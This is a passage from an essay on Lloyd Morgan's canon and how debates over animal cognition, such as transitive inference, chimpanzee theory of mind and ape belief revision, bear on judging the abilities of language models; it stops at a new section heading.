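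Textbooks often misread the canon as a version of Ockham's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, blames this partly on E. G. Boring's influential history of psychology. Morgan granted that crediting an animal with reason often seems simpler than working out how trial and error produced its behaviour, but he wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". His example was the Colorado canyon, which an earthquake would explain more simply than a river that wore away rock for ages.

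Morgan was less clear about what to do when both explanations fit. In some passages he only declined to accept the higher one, while in others he told his readers to accept the lower one. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, calls these the Restraining Canon and the Conservative Canon. The difference matters because accepting the lower explanation is a claim about the animal and needs its own evidence, whereas withholding judgement leaves the question open.

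### Reasons to prefer the lower explanation

Simplicity is still the most common defence of the canon, although Morgan himself rejected that defence. But there are several kinds of simplicity, and Fitzpatrick points out that they often favour different explanations.

| What researchers try to minimise | Explanation this tends to favour |
|---|---|
| The sophistication of the mental process | Association |
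| Separate evolutionary changes | A human-like process, if a close relative of ours behaves as we do |
| Assumptions about the animal's past experience | A more sophisticated process, if association would have required a special history of rewards |
| Differences from the way we explain people | A human-like process |

Elliott Sober argues, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that parsimony makes a hypothesis more plausible only when combined with background assumptions about the subject. He defended counting evolutionary changes by deriving the rule from assumptions about how descendants come to resemble their ancestors. A defender of Morgan's canon would need comparable assumptions to show that less sophisticated processes are more likely, and a general preference for simplicity doesn't supply them.

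Researchers can sometimes test two explanations without deciding which is simpler. Thomas describes a task in which an animal has to choose the odd one out of several objects. The animal may have a concept of oddity, or it may only have learned to use the result of its first choice with each new set. By one count, the concept requires four components of memory and the alternative requires three. But only an animal with the concept should beat chance on the first trial with new objects; the other should do so from the second trial on. Thomas and a colleague did not need to count memory components to find good evidence that animals can do the task without the concept.

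Associative learning might also deserve priority because it is widespread. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth argues that it makes sense to explain behaviour by processes known to be common among animals before turning to ones that are probably rare. The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich objects that this reasoning may be circular. If researchers credit associative learning whenever it fits as well as a rival does, they will report it nearly everywhere, and they cannot then use those published reports to justify giving it priority.

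Her objection works against one version of the argument but not another. Experiments on blocking show directly, without relying on the canon, that many kinds of animals learn by association. They don't show how much of an animal's more flexible behaviour this learning explains, since an animal that learns by association may also reason, as people do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a more limited use of the canon that avoids the circularity. If researchers know that a species has a certain associative ability, they should rule it out as an explanation before they infer, say, an understanding of causes.

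The philosopher Peter Carruthers makes a similar argument about metacognition, the ability to think about one's own mental states. He expects it to be rare because it is demanding and requires simpler kinds of thought first. Fitzpatrick accepts such reasoning in particular cases, and agrees that a fruit fly's brain is probably too small for metacognition. But nobody yet knows how common the ability is, and it would be much less surprising in a close relative of humans than in a fly.

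Morgan justified the canon on evolutionary grounds. He reasoned that higher faculties must evolve out of lower ones, so any given animal may have the lower without the higher. The philosopher Adrian Currie reads the canon in a similar way. On his account, the relevant factors are how old a trait is and how easily it evolves, because old and easily evolved traits should turn up in more species, however complex those traits are.

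Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) argue in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* that philosophers have been too quick to dismiss Morgan's reasoning. They find that it assumes that an animal with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. On these assumptions, a behaviour that the lower faculty can already produce is no evidence that the higher one evolved. Their main aim is to show where this argument fits into Morgan's thinking, not to defend the canon.

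The evolutionary argument is better than the appeal to simplicity, but it supports a starting estimate rather than a rule. Someone who knows nothing else about a species should expect it to have old and common traits, but researchers usually know more. Morgan himself stressed that natural selection adapts each species' mind to its own way of life, so minds should vary as much as bodies do. Enough evidence can also raise the odds of a higher process, however low they start, even while a lower explanation remains possible.

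### Should sceptics win by default?

Some researchers call the lower explanation the null hypothesis, a term from statistics that suggests the explanation stands until someone refutes it. To test whether crows use cars as nutcrackers, an experimenter might count how many nuts they drop onto a road with and without cars approaching. The null hypothesis is that any difference comes from other factors, such as the time of day or the distance to the nearest nut tree. It has priority because the experimenter can calculate how large a difference these factors would probably produce. Rejecting it shows only that cars affect the crows' behaviour, not that crows understand what cars do to nuts.

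The hypothesis that association explains a behaviour is a claim about a mechanism, not a null hypothesis in this sense, and no comparable calculation gives it priority. Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, therefore argue that sceptics must explain why their hypothesis should be the null rather than the hypothesis that animals have the psychological property in question.

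Fitzpatrick would abandon the canon altogether. If the evidence doesn't favour either explanation, researchers can remain neutral. Accepting the lower one by default can also discourage good research. Karl von Frisch needed decades to establish that honeybees communicate the location of food by dancing. Throughout that time he could have accepted the lower explanation that bees followed the scent of returning foragers, and he might then never have discovered the dance language.

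Merely declining to accept the higher explanation until someone has ruled out the lower one seems more reasonable. Fitzpatrick objects that this demands evidence only from those who favour the higher explanation. For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists assumed that conditioning explained all animal behaviour, and they needed better evidence too. He proposes Evidentialism, the rule that nobody should endorse one explanation over another, higher or lower, unless the evidence favours it. The evidence may include facts about the animal's brain, relatives and way of life as well as its behaviour.

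This agrees with the odds formula, which treats both hypotheses alike. Whatever is right in the canon can go into the starting odds, where researchers can debate it species by species. Evidentialism may be less of a change in practice than it sounds. Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues surveyed more than 200 comparative psychologists in 2025. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, these scientists do not seem to think that the canon separates associative from cognitive explanations, although much of the published debate assumes that it does.

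### Errors in both directions

People are biased towards higher explanations, so a defender of the canon might reply that a good rule should lean the other way. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving geometric shapes, and almost all of the viewers described the shapes in human terms, for example as fighting or chasing one another. Psychologists use "anthropomorphism" to mean attributing human qualities to something else without good reason. But people also make the opposite mistake, and a rule that always leans towards lower explanations makes that mistake more common.

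Frans de Waal coined the term "anthropodenial" for rejecting human-like explanations of animal behaviour whatever the evidence. In *The Mimicry Trap*, a 2026 paper on how people judge unfamiliar minds, Gilestro gives an example from insect research, his own field. Loukola and colleagues let bumblebees watch another bee roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. When the observers were alone, they rolled the nearest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen the other bee move, so they had not simply copied what they saw. Gilestro reports that critics respond to each such finding by claiming that insects run on reflexes and that any apparent flexibility is a human projection. It would be good science to propose a particular reflex and a way to test for it, but it is anthropodenial to be certain in advance that some reflex must be responsible.

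Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* describes a related error, anthropofabulation, which means judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of our own. For example, researchers have compared children sitting on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger behind Plexiglas, as if the caregiver's support could not affect the children's performance.

Buckner sees the same error in critics' complaint that neural networks need millions of examples to learn a category, while a person may need only one. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles. At 10 to 12 images per second, Buckner's figure for human vision, that is 6,000 to 7,200 views, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. Buckner suggests that tens of thousands of examples would be a fair count. One example is clearly too few, but Buckner's count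 is probably too high, because successive views of one toy are nearly identical, whereas the 14 million pictures in a standard training set show more than 20,000 kinds of things.

Anthropocentric bias is judging another system by human standards without justifying their use. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Rathkopf and Millière, 2026) identifies two forms specific to language models. The first, auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, when something incidental to the test may have caused the failure.

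An experiment by Hu and Frank shows how this can happen. Millière and Rathkopf described it in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024), an earlier version of the paper. One way to test a model's grammar is to ask it which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Another is to check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Models often did better on the second test. The first also requires an explicit judgement about grammar, which is a different skill from keeping track of grammar.

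Unequal preparation can have a similar effect. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models at matching verbs with distant subjects in deeply nested sentences. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, which the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a model's ability because the model works differently from a person. Suppose a network learns a general method of addition that no person uses. It can still add, unlike a network that has only memorised a long list of sums. Rathkopf and Millière are right that an unfamiliar method does not count against competence, but it does count against similarity. Someone who inferred similar cognition from similar training would therefore be wrong about this network.

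### What "lower" could mean for a language model

Morgan's scale was evolutionary, so it doesn't apply to language models. We can't infer what a network is likely to have learned from the age of a trait or the number of species that have it.

Fitzpatrick thinks that modern versions of the canon don't need an evolutionary scale if they rank processes by how sophisticated their functions are. For a language model, the ranking might go from recalling a stored answer, to following regularities in wording, to applying a general method. Such a ranking can help researchers remember which rival explanations to test, but it doesn't show that the less sophisticated processes are more probable.

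A task that is easy for a person may be hard for a model. Any child who can spell can count the letter "r" in "strawberry", but early language models often got it wrong, partly because they received words in chunks rather than as individual letters. Explaining a model's behavior by letter counting therefore assumes a skill that is basic for a person but demanding for the model.

Storage also limits what a model can have memorised. Gilestro calculates that a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text takes up between 4 and 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times as much. The model cannot have stored all of that text, so a sceptic cannot explain everything it does by memory, although it may still have memorised the answer to a particular question.

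Even the assumption that a higher faculty requires a lower one can fail. Millière and Rathkopf describe a network that Nanda and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic. The network memorised answers and also formed a general method, but the memorised answers interfered with the method until a later phase of training removed them. The network then had the more sophisticated process without the simpler one that came before it.

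A better substitute for Morgan's scale would be to train many networks on the same task and count how many memorise it and how many learn a general method. The counts would have to be made separately for each set of training data, because transformers in the ring task learned either a rule or a list of pairs depending on how often each image appeared. Researchers can do this with small networks, but training hundreds of copies of the largest models would be far too expensive.

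### "Just a next-token predictor"

A simple training objective need not produce a simple system. Some critics nonetheless place language models at the bottom of Morgan's psychological scale, arguing that a model is just a next-token predictor and so cannot think. Hussain and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, evolution has made people just "next-child producers".

Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. For example, the environment in which people evolved may have been richer than online text, and so more likely to produce cognition. But they see no reason why learning to predict text could not produce it too. They add that saying models "just" predict text leaves out the later training with feedback and reward, although training on prediction still uses most of the data and computing power.

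They similarly argue that critics who say models only memorise need to show how much a model relies on memory and why that would rule out cognition, since people also rely on memory in tests of reasoning.

These replies show that the dismissal fails, but they do not establish that models think, and Hussain and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They also do not address whether a model's cognition would be human-like.

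Gilestro calls a broader pattern the mimicry trap. Someone already convinced that a certain kind of being cannot be intelligent sees it do something that would count as intelligent in anyone else, and calls it mere imitation. The historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry. In 1772 printers refused to publish her poems because they did not believe she had written them. Eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her and confirmed that she had, yet Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet. Gilestro argues that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind, but compares only the form of the reasoning, not the wrongs involved.

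Sceptics can avoid the trap by saying what evidence would change their minds. Gilestro sets conditions for a serious answer: it must describe a test that someone could run, the same result must count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal, and the sceptic must commit to the answer before seeing the result.

Suppose a sceptic cannot answer, and says that a model lacks "real understanding" but that a system with it would behave in exactly the same way and look the same inside. Every observation is then equally likely under both hypotheses, so by the odds formula, no observation can change the sceptic's odds.

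Gilestro then argues that the burden of proof has shifted, so that anyone who flatly denies that language models are intelligent must now give an argument. Part of the evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could then read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. This is strong evidence that the network had learned more than which moves tend to follow which. But shifting the burden replaces one default with another, and Fitzpatrick's objection to the canon applies to the new default too. People who believe that a model reasons as humans do should also say in advance what would change their minds.

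A sceptic can accept all this and still reasonably want stronger evidence for a language model than for a crow. A crow has never read how people solve puzzles, so if it solves one, the rival explanations have to come from its inborn habits and its own experience, and a careful experimenter can limit both. A language model may have copied almost any human-like response from its training text, or assembled it from several people's answers. These extra rival explanations mean that the response barely changes the odds of similar cognition, as with the copied signature in the earlier worked example.

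People apply the same rule elsewhere, so it is not a double standard. A parrot that says "good morning" does not impress us much if it hears the phrase every day, and a perfect exam score is weaker evidence of a pupil's ability if the pupil may have seen the questions beforehand.

The sceptic can also meet Gilestro's conditions by naming tests in which copying would not help. Gilestro accepts that researchers should check whether test questions appeared in the training text, and that a model trained on human discourse might only simulate it. But Gilestro rejects using the possibility of copying to dismiss every result without checking. Human mathematicians also learn from solved problems, and nobody asks them to prove they have never seen a similar one.

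Mathematics offers some of the clearest tests. Gilestro cites a research agent, built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, that worked on 700 open problems from a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures and produced new solutions to five of them. Because these solutions were new, the model cannot have copied them whole, but it may have learned the individual steps from human proofs. The result also doesn't show whether the model combined those steps as a mathematician would.

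### The costs of being wrong

In practice, Morgan's canon treats overestimating an animal's cognition as a worse mistake than underestimating it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that when research has clear policy applications, scientists should set the standard of evidence according to the harm each mistake would do. The harm can be considerable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case of Tommy, a chimpanzee seen living alone in a dark shed. In 2013 lawyers asked a New York court to make his holder justify keeping him there, citing research on chimpanzee cognition to argue that solitary confinement harmed him.

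Under Birch's criterion, an animal welfare scientist should accept that a species has a certain mental state, for the purposes of a particular policy, if and only if accepting it has better expected consequences for welfare than not accepting it. Consider a simplified case in which only mistakes do harm. Let p be the probability that the species feels pain, M the harm of wrongly denying it and F the harm of wrongly affirming it. The scientist should accept that the species feels pain if

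p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as p > F / (F + M). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. If wrongly denying pain would do nine times as much harm, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

Agreeing on a threshold is difficult in real cases. For sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain, Birch proposed that one credible indicator in one species should be enough for its whole order (all octopuses, for instance, belong to a single order). Michael Woodruff considers this standard too lenient and would require many more independent indicators. Rachael Brown considers it too strict when no single indicator reaches statistical significance but several weak lines of evidence point towards sentience.

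An invented example supports Brown's objection. Suppose the odds of being sentient start at 1 to 9 for each of two species. The first has one credible indicator, ten times as likely in a sentient species as in a non-sentient one, which raises the odds to 10 to 9, or a probability of about 53 per cent. The second has four independent indicators, each only twice as likely in a sentient species, which together multiply the odds by 16 and make the probability 64 per cent. A rule that required one credible indicator would accept the first species and reject the second, although the second is more likely to be sentient.

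Birch's approach also separates accepting a claim from believing it. With a threshold of 10 per cent, a scientist may have to accept a claim that is probably false. Scientists could avoid some confusion by reporting the probability and leaving the threshold to whoever has to act on the claim. This would be especially useful for language models, because people use the same model for very different purposes. A teacher who asks a model which mistakes pupils are likely to make in a sum loses little if the model doesn't add the way pupils do. A hospital that expects a model to make only the kinds of mistakes a doctor would, and checks for no others, could harm a patient.

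## What disputes over animal reasoning teach about tests

Researchers can agree on how much evidence to demand and still lack an experiment that could supply it. In several long disputes over animal reasoning, both sides accepted that the animals had succeeded but disagreed about how. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence does not settle what to believe about a hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can arise when two hypotheses fit the results equally well, or when a hypothesis fails a test, because the researchers may have assumed something false when they designed the test.

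### Why an animal might choose B over D

Someone who knows that Alice is taller than Betty and that Betty is taller than Carol can work out that Alice is taller than Carol. Psychologists call this a transitive inference. Jean Piaget thought that children could not do this until about age seven. The review *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains why later researchers changed the test. Younger children might have failed only because they forgot the premises, so the new version trained them thoroughly first. Children could also pass the old test without inferring anything, because Alice was always the taller one and Carol never was. The new version used five items, A to E, in four training pairs, so researchers could test B against D. Each ranks higher in one training pair and lower in another, and the two never appear together during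 training.

In the animal version, an experimenter rewards the animal for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, then lets it choose between B and D. Brendan McGonigle and Margaret Chalmers reported in 1977 that squirrel monkeys chose B about 90 per cent of the time. Pigeons, rats and members of the crow family also make this kind of inference, according to Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*.

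The animal may have arranged the items in order and picked the one nearer the front, or it may have learned a separate value for each item from the rewards. *Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility*, which gave mice a touchscreen version of the task, explains how these values could differ even though B and D are each correct in one pair and wrong in another. A always brings food, so an animal soon stops choosing B when A is there, and it rarely goes unrewarded for choosing B. C brings food only some of the time, so the animal wrongly chooses D over C more often than it chooses B over A.

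Suppose an animal has had 100 trials with each pair and chose correctly 95 times with A and B, 85 times with B and C, 75 times with C and D, and 90 times with D and E.

| Item | Choices that brought food | Choices that did not | Share that brought food |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 85 | 5 | 0.94 |
| C | 75 | 15 | 0.83 |
| D | 90 | 25 | 0.78 |
| E | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If error correction updates an item's value each time the animal chooses it, the value settles near the share of those choices that brought food, as in the explanation of the crows' apparent statistical reasoning. B then has a higher value than D, so the animal can choose B without knowing that the items form a series.

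People and animals usually do better when the two items are further apart in the series. This symbolic distance effect cannot separate the two explanations, because either could produce it. An ordered representation could do so because distant positions on a line are harder to confuse. The values in the table could do so because they differ more for items further apart. The average difference is 0.25 for neighbouring items, 0.39 for items two places apart, 0.58 for items three places apart and 1 for A and E.

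Extra practice with one pair can test whether an animal relies on simple tallies of reward. If the animal correctly chooses D over E another 500 times, the share of its D choices that were rewarded rises to 0.96. That is higher than B's share, so an animal relying on these values should now choose D over B. The mouse study cites an experiment in which animals still chose B after extended training with D and E. *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* used a seven-item list and repeated the last pair, F and G, many times before ordinary training began. Neither the monkeys nor the people later favoured F. These results are evidence against reliance on simple reward tallies, although the mouse study notes that more complex reward-based models fit animals' choices well.

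Macaques can also carry an order from one task to another. In *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques*, Jensen, Altschul and colleagues (2013) taught monkeys some lists by having them touch all the items on a screen in the right order, with food only at the end. When the monkeys then saw the same items in pairs and had to choose the earlier one, they had an advantage from the first trials. It is hard to see how reward values could explain this, because the last item was closest to the food and should, if anything, have had the highest value, yet the correct choice was always the earlier item.

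Other animals may use other methods. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training* favours the reward explanation for bees that learned a series of smells. *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* finds that an associative model cannot fully explain some hens' choices, and suggests that strategies vary within a species. Two hens could therefore both choose B over D for different reasons. *Individual differences could explain the failure in transitive inference formation in pigeons* suggests that such variation could also explain why pigeons failed when correct choices brought food only some of the time.

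### An order that nobody programmed

An ordered representation may sound much more sophisticated than a set of reward values, but a network can acquire one through ordinary error correction. Samuel Lippl and colleagues showed this mathematically in 2024, and Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, extend the theory. Consider a learner that gives each item a number, r, and compares two items by subtraction:

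score for j over k = r(j) − r(k)

The learner chooses j when the score is positive. Suppose training pushes the score towards 1 whenever j is the correct choice. The learner can then score 1 on all four training pairs by giving A to E the numbers 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. B's number is 2 higher than D's, so the learner chooses B over D even though the two never appeared together. The score is larger for items that are further apart, which produces the distance effect.

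This learner also has one number per item, but unlike an animal that keeps a separate value for each, it changes its numbers according to the error for the pair. Once D's number exceeds E's by 1, no error remains, so further practice with that pair does not raise D. The learner could therefore pass the overtraining test without anything resembling logical deduction. If the extra practice came first, as it did for the macaques, the learner would briefly favour F until the rest of the training corrected this bias. The macaques showed no such bias, so even this model may be too simple to explain their behaviour.

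Networks do not always learn the order of a series. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained transformers on neighbouring pairs from series of seven images. When the series stayed the same throughout training, the network stored it in its weights, made transitive inferences and showed the distance effect. When each prompt instead contained a new series and the answers for its neighbouring pairs, the network learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its answer. This worked perfectly in training but failed on new pairs from the middle of the series. The network still did better than chance on pairs that included the first or last item, a shortcut that is unavailable when B is tested against D.

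This kind of network succeeded when training included more distant pairs, or when the researchers first trained it to fit linear relationships between numbers, so the failure did not show that it was incapable of the inference. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* found that successful networks can use different solutions, which predict different patterns of behaviour. People who had to hold one item in memory before seeing the next behaved in ways that did not fit one intuitive class of these networks.

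People can also reach the answer one premise at a time. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, two steps will both succeed 90 per cent of the time, but six will all succeed only 74 per cent of the time. Accuracy should therefore fall with distance, whereas it usually rises.

Russin, Kim and colleagues found both patterns in the same 40 people. The participants first learned a series of seven items with feedback. When tested on those items from memory, they were more accurate on distant pairs, but when they had to combine relations between new items shown on the screen, they were less accurate and slower on distant pairs. Of 18 language models, 15 showed the same contrast between familiar facts, such as which countries have larger populations, and invented statements about people's heights.

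The researchers then intervened in one of these models, Qwen3-32B. Erasing the part of its internal activity that encoded a familiar order impaired its comparisons from memory but not its step-by-step reasoning. Disabling 32 attention heads that attend to the premises had the opposite effect. In this model, at least, the two patterns of error come from largely separate mechanisms.

Russin, Kim and colleagues know of no non-human animal that has shown the reversed distance effect, but this does not yet show that only humans make inferences step by step. Animal experiments usually repeat the same few pairs until the animal knows them well, and people stop reasoning step by step under the same condition. A fair test would need to give an animal several new relations at once and a reason to combine them.

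### The pigeon, the box and the banana

During the First World War, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler watched chimpanzees move boxes under a hanging banana and climb up to get it. The solution often came suddenly after a period of failure, and Köhler attributed it to insight. In 1984, Robert Epstein and colleagues gave pigeons a similar problem with a small box and a toy banana. The successful birds had separately learned to push a box towards a green spot on the floor, and to climb onto a fixed box and peck the banana hanging above it. They had also learned that jumping or flying at the banana brought no food.

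In the test, the banana hung out of reach and the box stood elsewhere. The birds looked from one to the other for a while, then pushed the box under the banana, stopped, climbed up and pecked. Pigeons that had learned to climb and peck but not to push did not solve the problem. Those that had learned to push the box without aiming it at a target pushed it around aimlessly.

As with Morgan's dog and the latch, someone who saw only the finished performance could have mistaken the result of earlier training for sudden understanding. Epstein and colleagues also varied the training and found which parts of it the solution depended on.

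But the birds' training does not fully explain what they did. Nobody had taught them to push the box towards the banana, so something had to connect the two skills. Epstein suggested that the birds generalised from the green spot to the banana, and that once the box was under the banana, the scene resembled the one in which they had learned to climb. A bird that understood why the box was useful would have behaved the same way.

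Robert Cook and Catherine Fowler tested these explanations against each other in 2014. They first replicated the original result, then gave pigeons two boxes with identical reward histories, only one of which the birds could stand on. A bird that understood the purpose of the box should have moved only the one that would support it. The pigeons pushed both, which revealed more about how they solved the task than their earlier success had.

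Repeated testing also gives an animal more experience. In *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken*, only one of 12 apes passed the first test. Somewhat more passed after several small changes to the procedure. On its own, this improvement could mean either that the apes needed some experience before they could make the inference or that they learned a trick that required no inference.

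### What a chimpanzee knows about its rival

In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. Early experiments, in which chimpanzees begged for food from people who could or could not see them, gave discouraging results. Brian Hare, Josep Call and colleagues suspected the animals would do better in a competition.

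In experiments published in 2000, a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee faced each other across a room containing two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. The subordinate preferred the piece that the dominant could not see. Transparent barriers did not produce this preference, so the animals were not simply drawn to food near a barrier.

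Further experiments in 2001 tested whether subordinates kept track of what their rival had seen earlier. The subordinate watched an experimenter hide food while the dominant either watched too or could not see. Subordinates were more willing to go for the food when the dominant had not seen where it was hidden. They were also more willing when the experimenters replaced a dominant that had watched with one that had not.

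Sceptics replied that a rule about behaviour could explain each result. For the first experiments, the rule might be "avoid food that a dominant chimpanzee is facing". For the later ones, it might be "avoid food if this particular dominant was present and facing the food when it was hidden". Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that such experiments could not show that chimpanzees attribute mental states. A chimpanzee that thinks about what its rival sees must work this out from the direction of the rival's face and any barriers in between. A sceptic can always suppose that the chimpanzee predicts the rival's behaviour directly from those observations, without thinking about what the rival sees.

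Michael Tomasello and Josep Call replied in 2006 that many different results have one explanation, which is that chimpanzees understand something about what others see and know. The sceptics, they said, need a separate, ad hoc rule for each result. Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers added that the rule account explains new findings only after they are discovered, rather than predicting them.

This is a good argument, but its strength depends on whether the sceptic names the rules before seeing the results. Suppose the mindreading hypothesis gives each of five future results a probability of 0.8. A sceptic who says only that chimpanzees follow some rules might give each a probability of 0.5. If all five results occur, each multiplies the odds of mindreading by 1.6, for a total factor of about 10. But a sceptic who names five suitable rules beforehand predicts the results just as well. The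 dispute is then about how likely chimpanzees are to have all five rules, which depends on what they have had a chance to learn.

Defenders of mindreading have also adjusted their account after failures. When Povinelli's laboratory did not reproduce the original preference, other researchers suggested that the two pieces of food had been too close together for a subordinate to gain anything by choosing the hidden one. They tested this by varying the distance, and the results supported them. Their response was reasonable, but if researchers adjust a hypothesis after every failure, it eventually stops making predictions.

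Fumihiro Kano, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues published a better test in 2019. They gave apes experience with a new kind of barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Up close, it was still opaque for some apes, but others could see through it. All the apes then watched a film in which a man saw someone hide an object in one of two places. While the man was behind the same kind of barrier, the object was moved and then taken away. An eye tracker recorded where the apes looked as he came back to search.

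Apes that had found the barrier opaque tended to look where the man last had reason to think the object was, while apes that had been able to see through it showed no such tendency. Both groups saw the same film, so no rule about the man's visible behaviour can explain the difference. The apes had to apply what they had learned about their own view to someone else's.

A sceptic can still propose that apes follow a rule such as "a person behind something that blocks my view will return to where he last faced the object". But an ape following this rule would be using its own experience to work out what the other individual can respond to, which is much of what people mean by understanding that someone cannot see. This would still not show that apes represent a false belief as such, because they might register only that the man had lost contact with the object. The eye-movement measure also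 has weaknesses, since several laboratories have had trouble reproducing similar results in human infants and adults.

### Pretend juice

Povinelli has raised a similar objection to a recent experiment with Kanzi, the bonobo whose understanding of spoken requests had been tested in the 1980s. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye (2026) tested whether he could keep track of an imaginary object. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Apes Play Pretend?*, a researcher pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two transparent, empty cups, and then pretended to pour one of them back. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the other cup 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

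Kanzi might have believed that there was real juice in the cup. To test this, the researchers offered him a cup of real juice and one that they had only pretended to fill. He chose the real juice 77.8 per cent of the time, according to Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*. In a third experiment, he located a pretend grape in 68.9 per cent of trials.

Kanzi's choice of real juice is good evidence that he did not confuse pretence with reality, but it does less to explain how he found the pretend juice. In Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?*, Povinelli suggests that Kanzi may have recognised which cup the researcher had not touched. In the first experiment, the researcher handled the wrong cup last, so an animal that avoided the last cup handled would answer correctly without imagining anything.

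The two explanations predict different choices if the last action fills a cup. Suppose a researcher pretends to empty both cups and then to refill one. An animal that follows the pretence should choose the refilled cup, while one that avoids the last cup touched should choose the other. Tomasello told the Associated Press that he would need to see Kanzi pretend to pour water himself. That would be impressive, but even if Kanzi failed to do it, he might still be able to follow someone else's pretence, since understanding an action and producing it are different abilities.

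Bastos and Krupenye suggest that the capacity probably dates back 6 to 9 million years, to the common ancestor of people and bonobos. The experiment supports this only weakly, because Kanzi grew up among people and learned to communicate with symbols. His upbringing may have given him an ability that other bonobos never develop. He died in 2025, so only experiments with other apes can settle this.

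### Changing a choice when the evidence changes

*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) presents stronger evidence of a sophisticated ability. At a sanctuary in Uganda, the researchers hid food in one of two boxes, gave a chimpanzee a clue and let it choose. They then gave it a clue pointing to the other box and let it choose again.

In the first of two experiments described in Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025), the weak clue was a rattle and the strong one was a view of the food through glass. In the second, the weak clue was a trace of food and the strong one was a rattle. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference summary, reports that 15 chimpanzees took part. In both experiments, they were more likely to switch choices when the weak clue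 came first (χ² = 14.03 and 20.52, both p < 0.001).

A chimpanzee that always followed the rattle would have failed one of these experiments, but one that always ranked the sight of food above a rattle, and a rattle above crumbs, would pass both without thinking about evidence. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, said in *The evolution of rationality* (Krywko, 2025) that many other animals would probably pass too.

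The later experiments were harder to explain this way. Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* describes one in which the chimpanzees heard either the same rattle again or the sound of a second piece of food dropping into the box. They were more likely to change their minds after the new sound. A fixed ranking doesn't predict this, although the chimpanzees might simply have responded less to a noise they had just heard.

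The last experiment tested whether chimpanzees would change their choice when new information undermined the original clue. A chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In a visual version, the chimpanzee thought it saw food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a picture of an apple or a clear screen. The 22 chimpanzees switched more often when the new information undermined the first clue (χ² = 16.27, p < 0.001).

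The leaf serves as a control. If the chimpanzees had merely avoided any box that turned out to contain something inedible, the leaf should have had the same effect as the stone. The chimpanzees were also more selective than other subjects have been. *Nonverbal Rationality?* reports that two-year-old children, dogs and pigs responded to unreliable evidence unselectively, though to different degrees.

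Schleihauf and colleagues attribute the chimpanzees' choices to metacognition, in this case thinking about their own reasons for a belief. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* explains why this would go beyond revising a belief. People often give up a belief automatically, as when they expect tomatoes in the pantry and find none. But recognising that the evidence for a belief was misleading seems to require thinking about the evidence itself.

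The best rival explanation is that the chimpanzees reasoned only about the box, not about their own evidence. Food could have caused the rattle, but when a stone appears, it accounts for the noise and makes food less likely. An animal could make this inference by thinking only about stones, food and noises. It would still be reasoning about causes, which is far more than following a fixed ranking of clues, but it would not be thinking about its own thoughts.

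To separate the two, experimenters might check whether a chimpanzee looks for more information before choosing when it has just learned that a clue was misleading. Even then, the form of its thoughts would be uncertain, and they might consist mainly of pictures. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Krupenye, who was not involved in the study, agrees that the study reveals a complex awareness but takes no position on what the thoughts contain.

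### Comparing mistakes as well as successes

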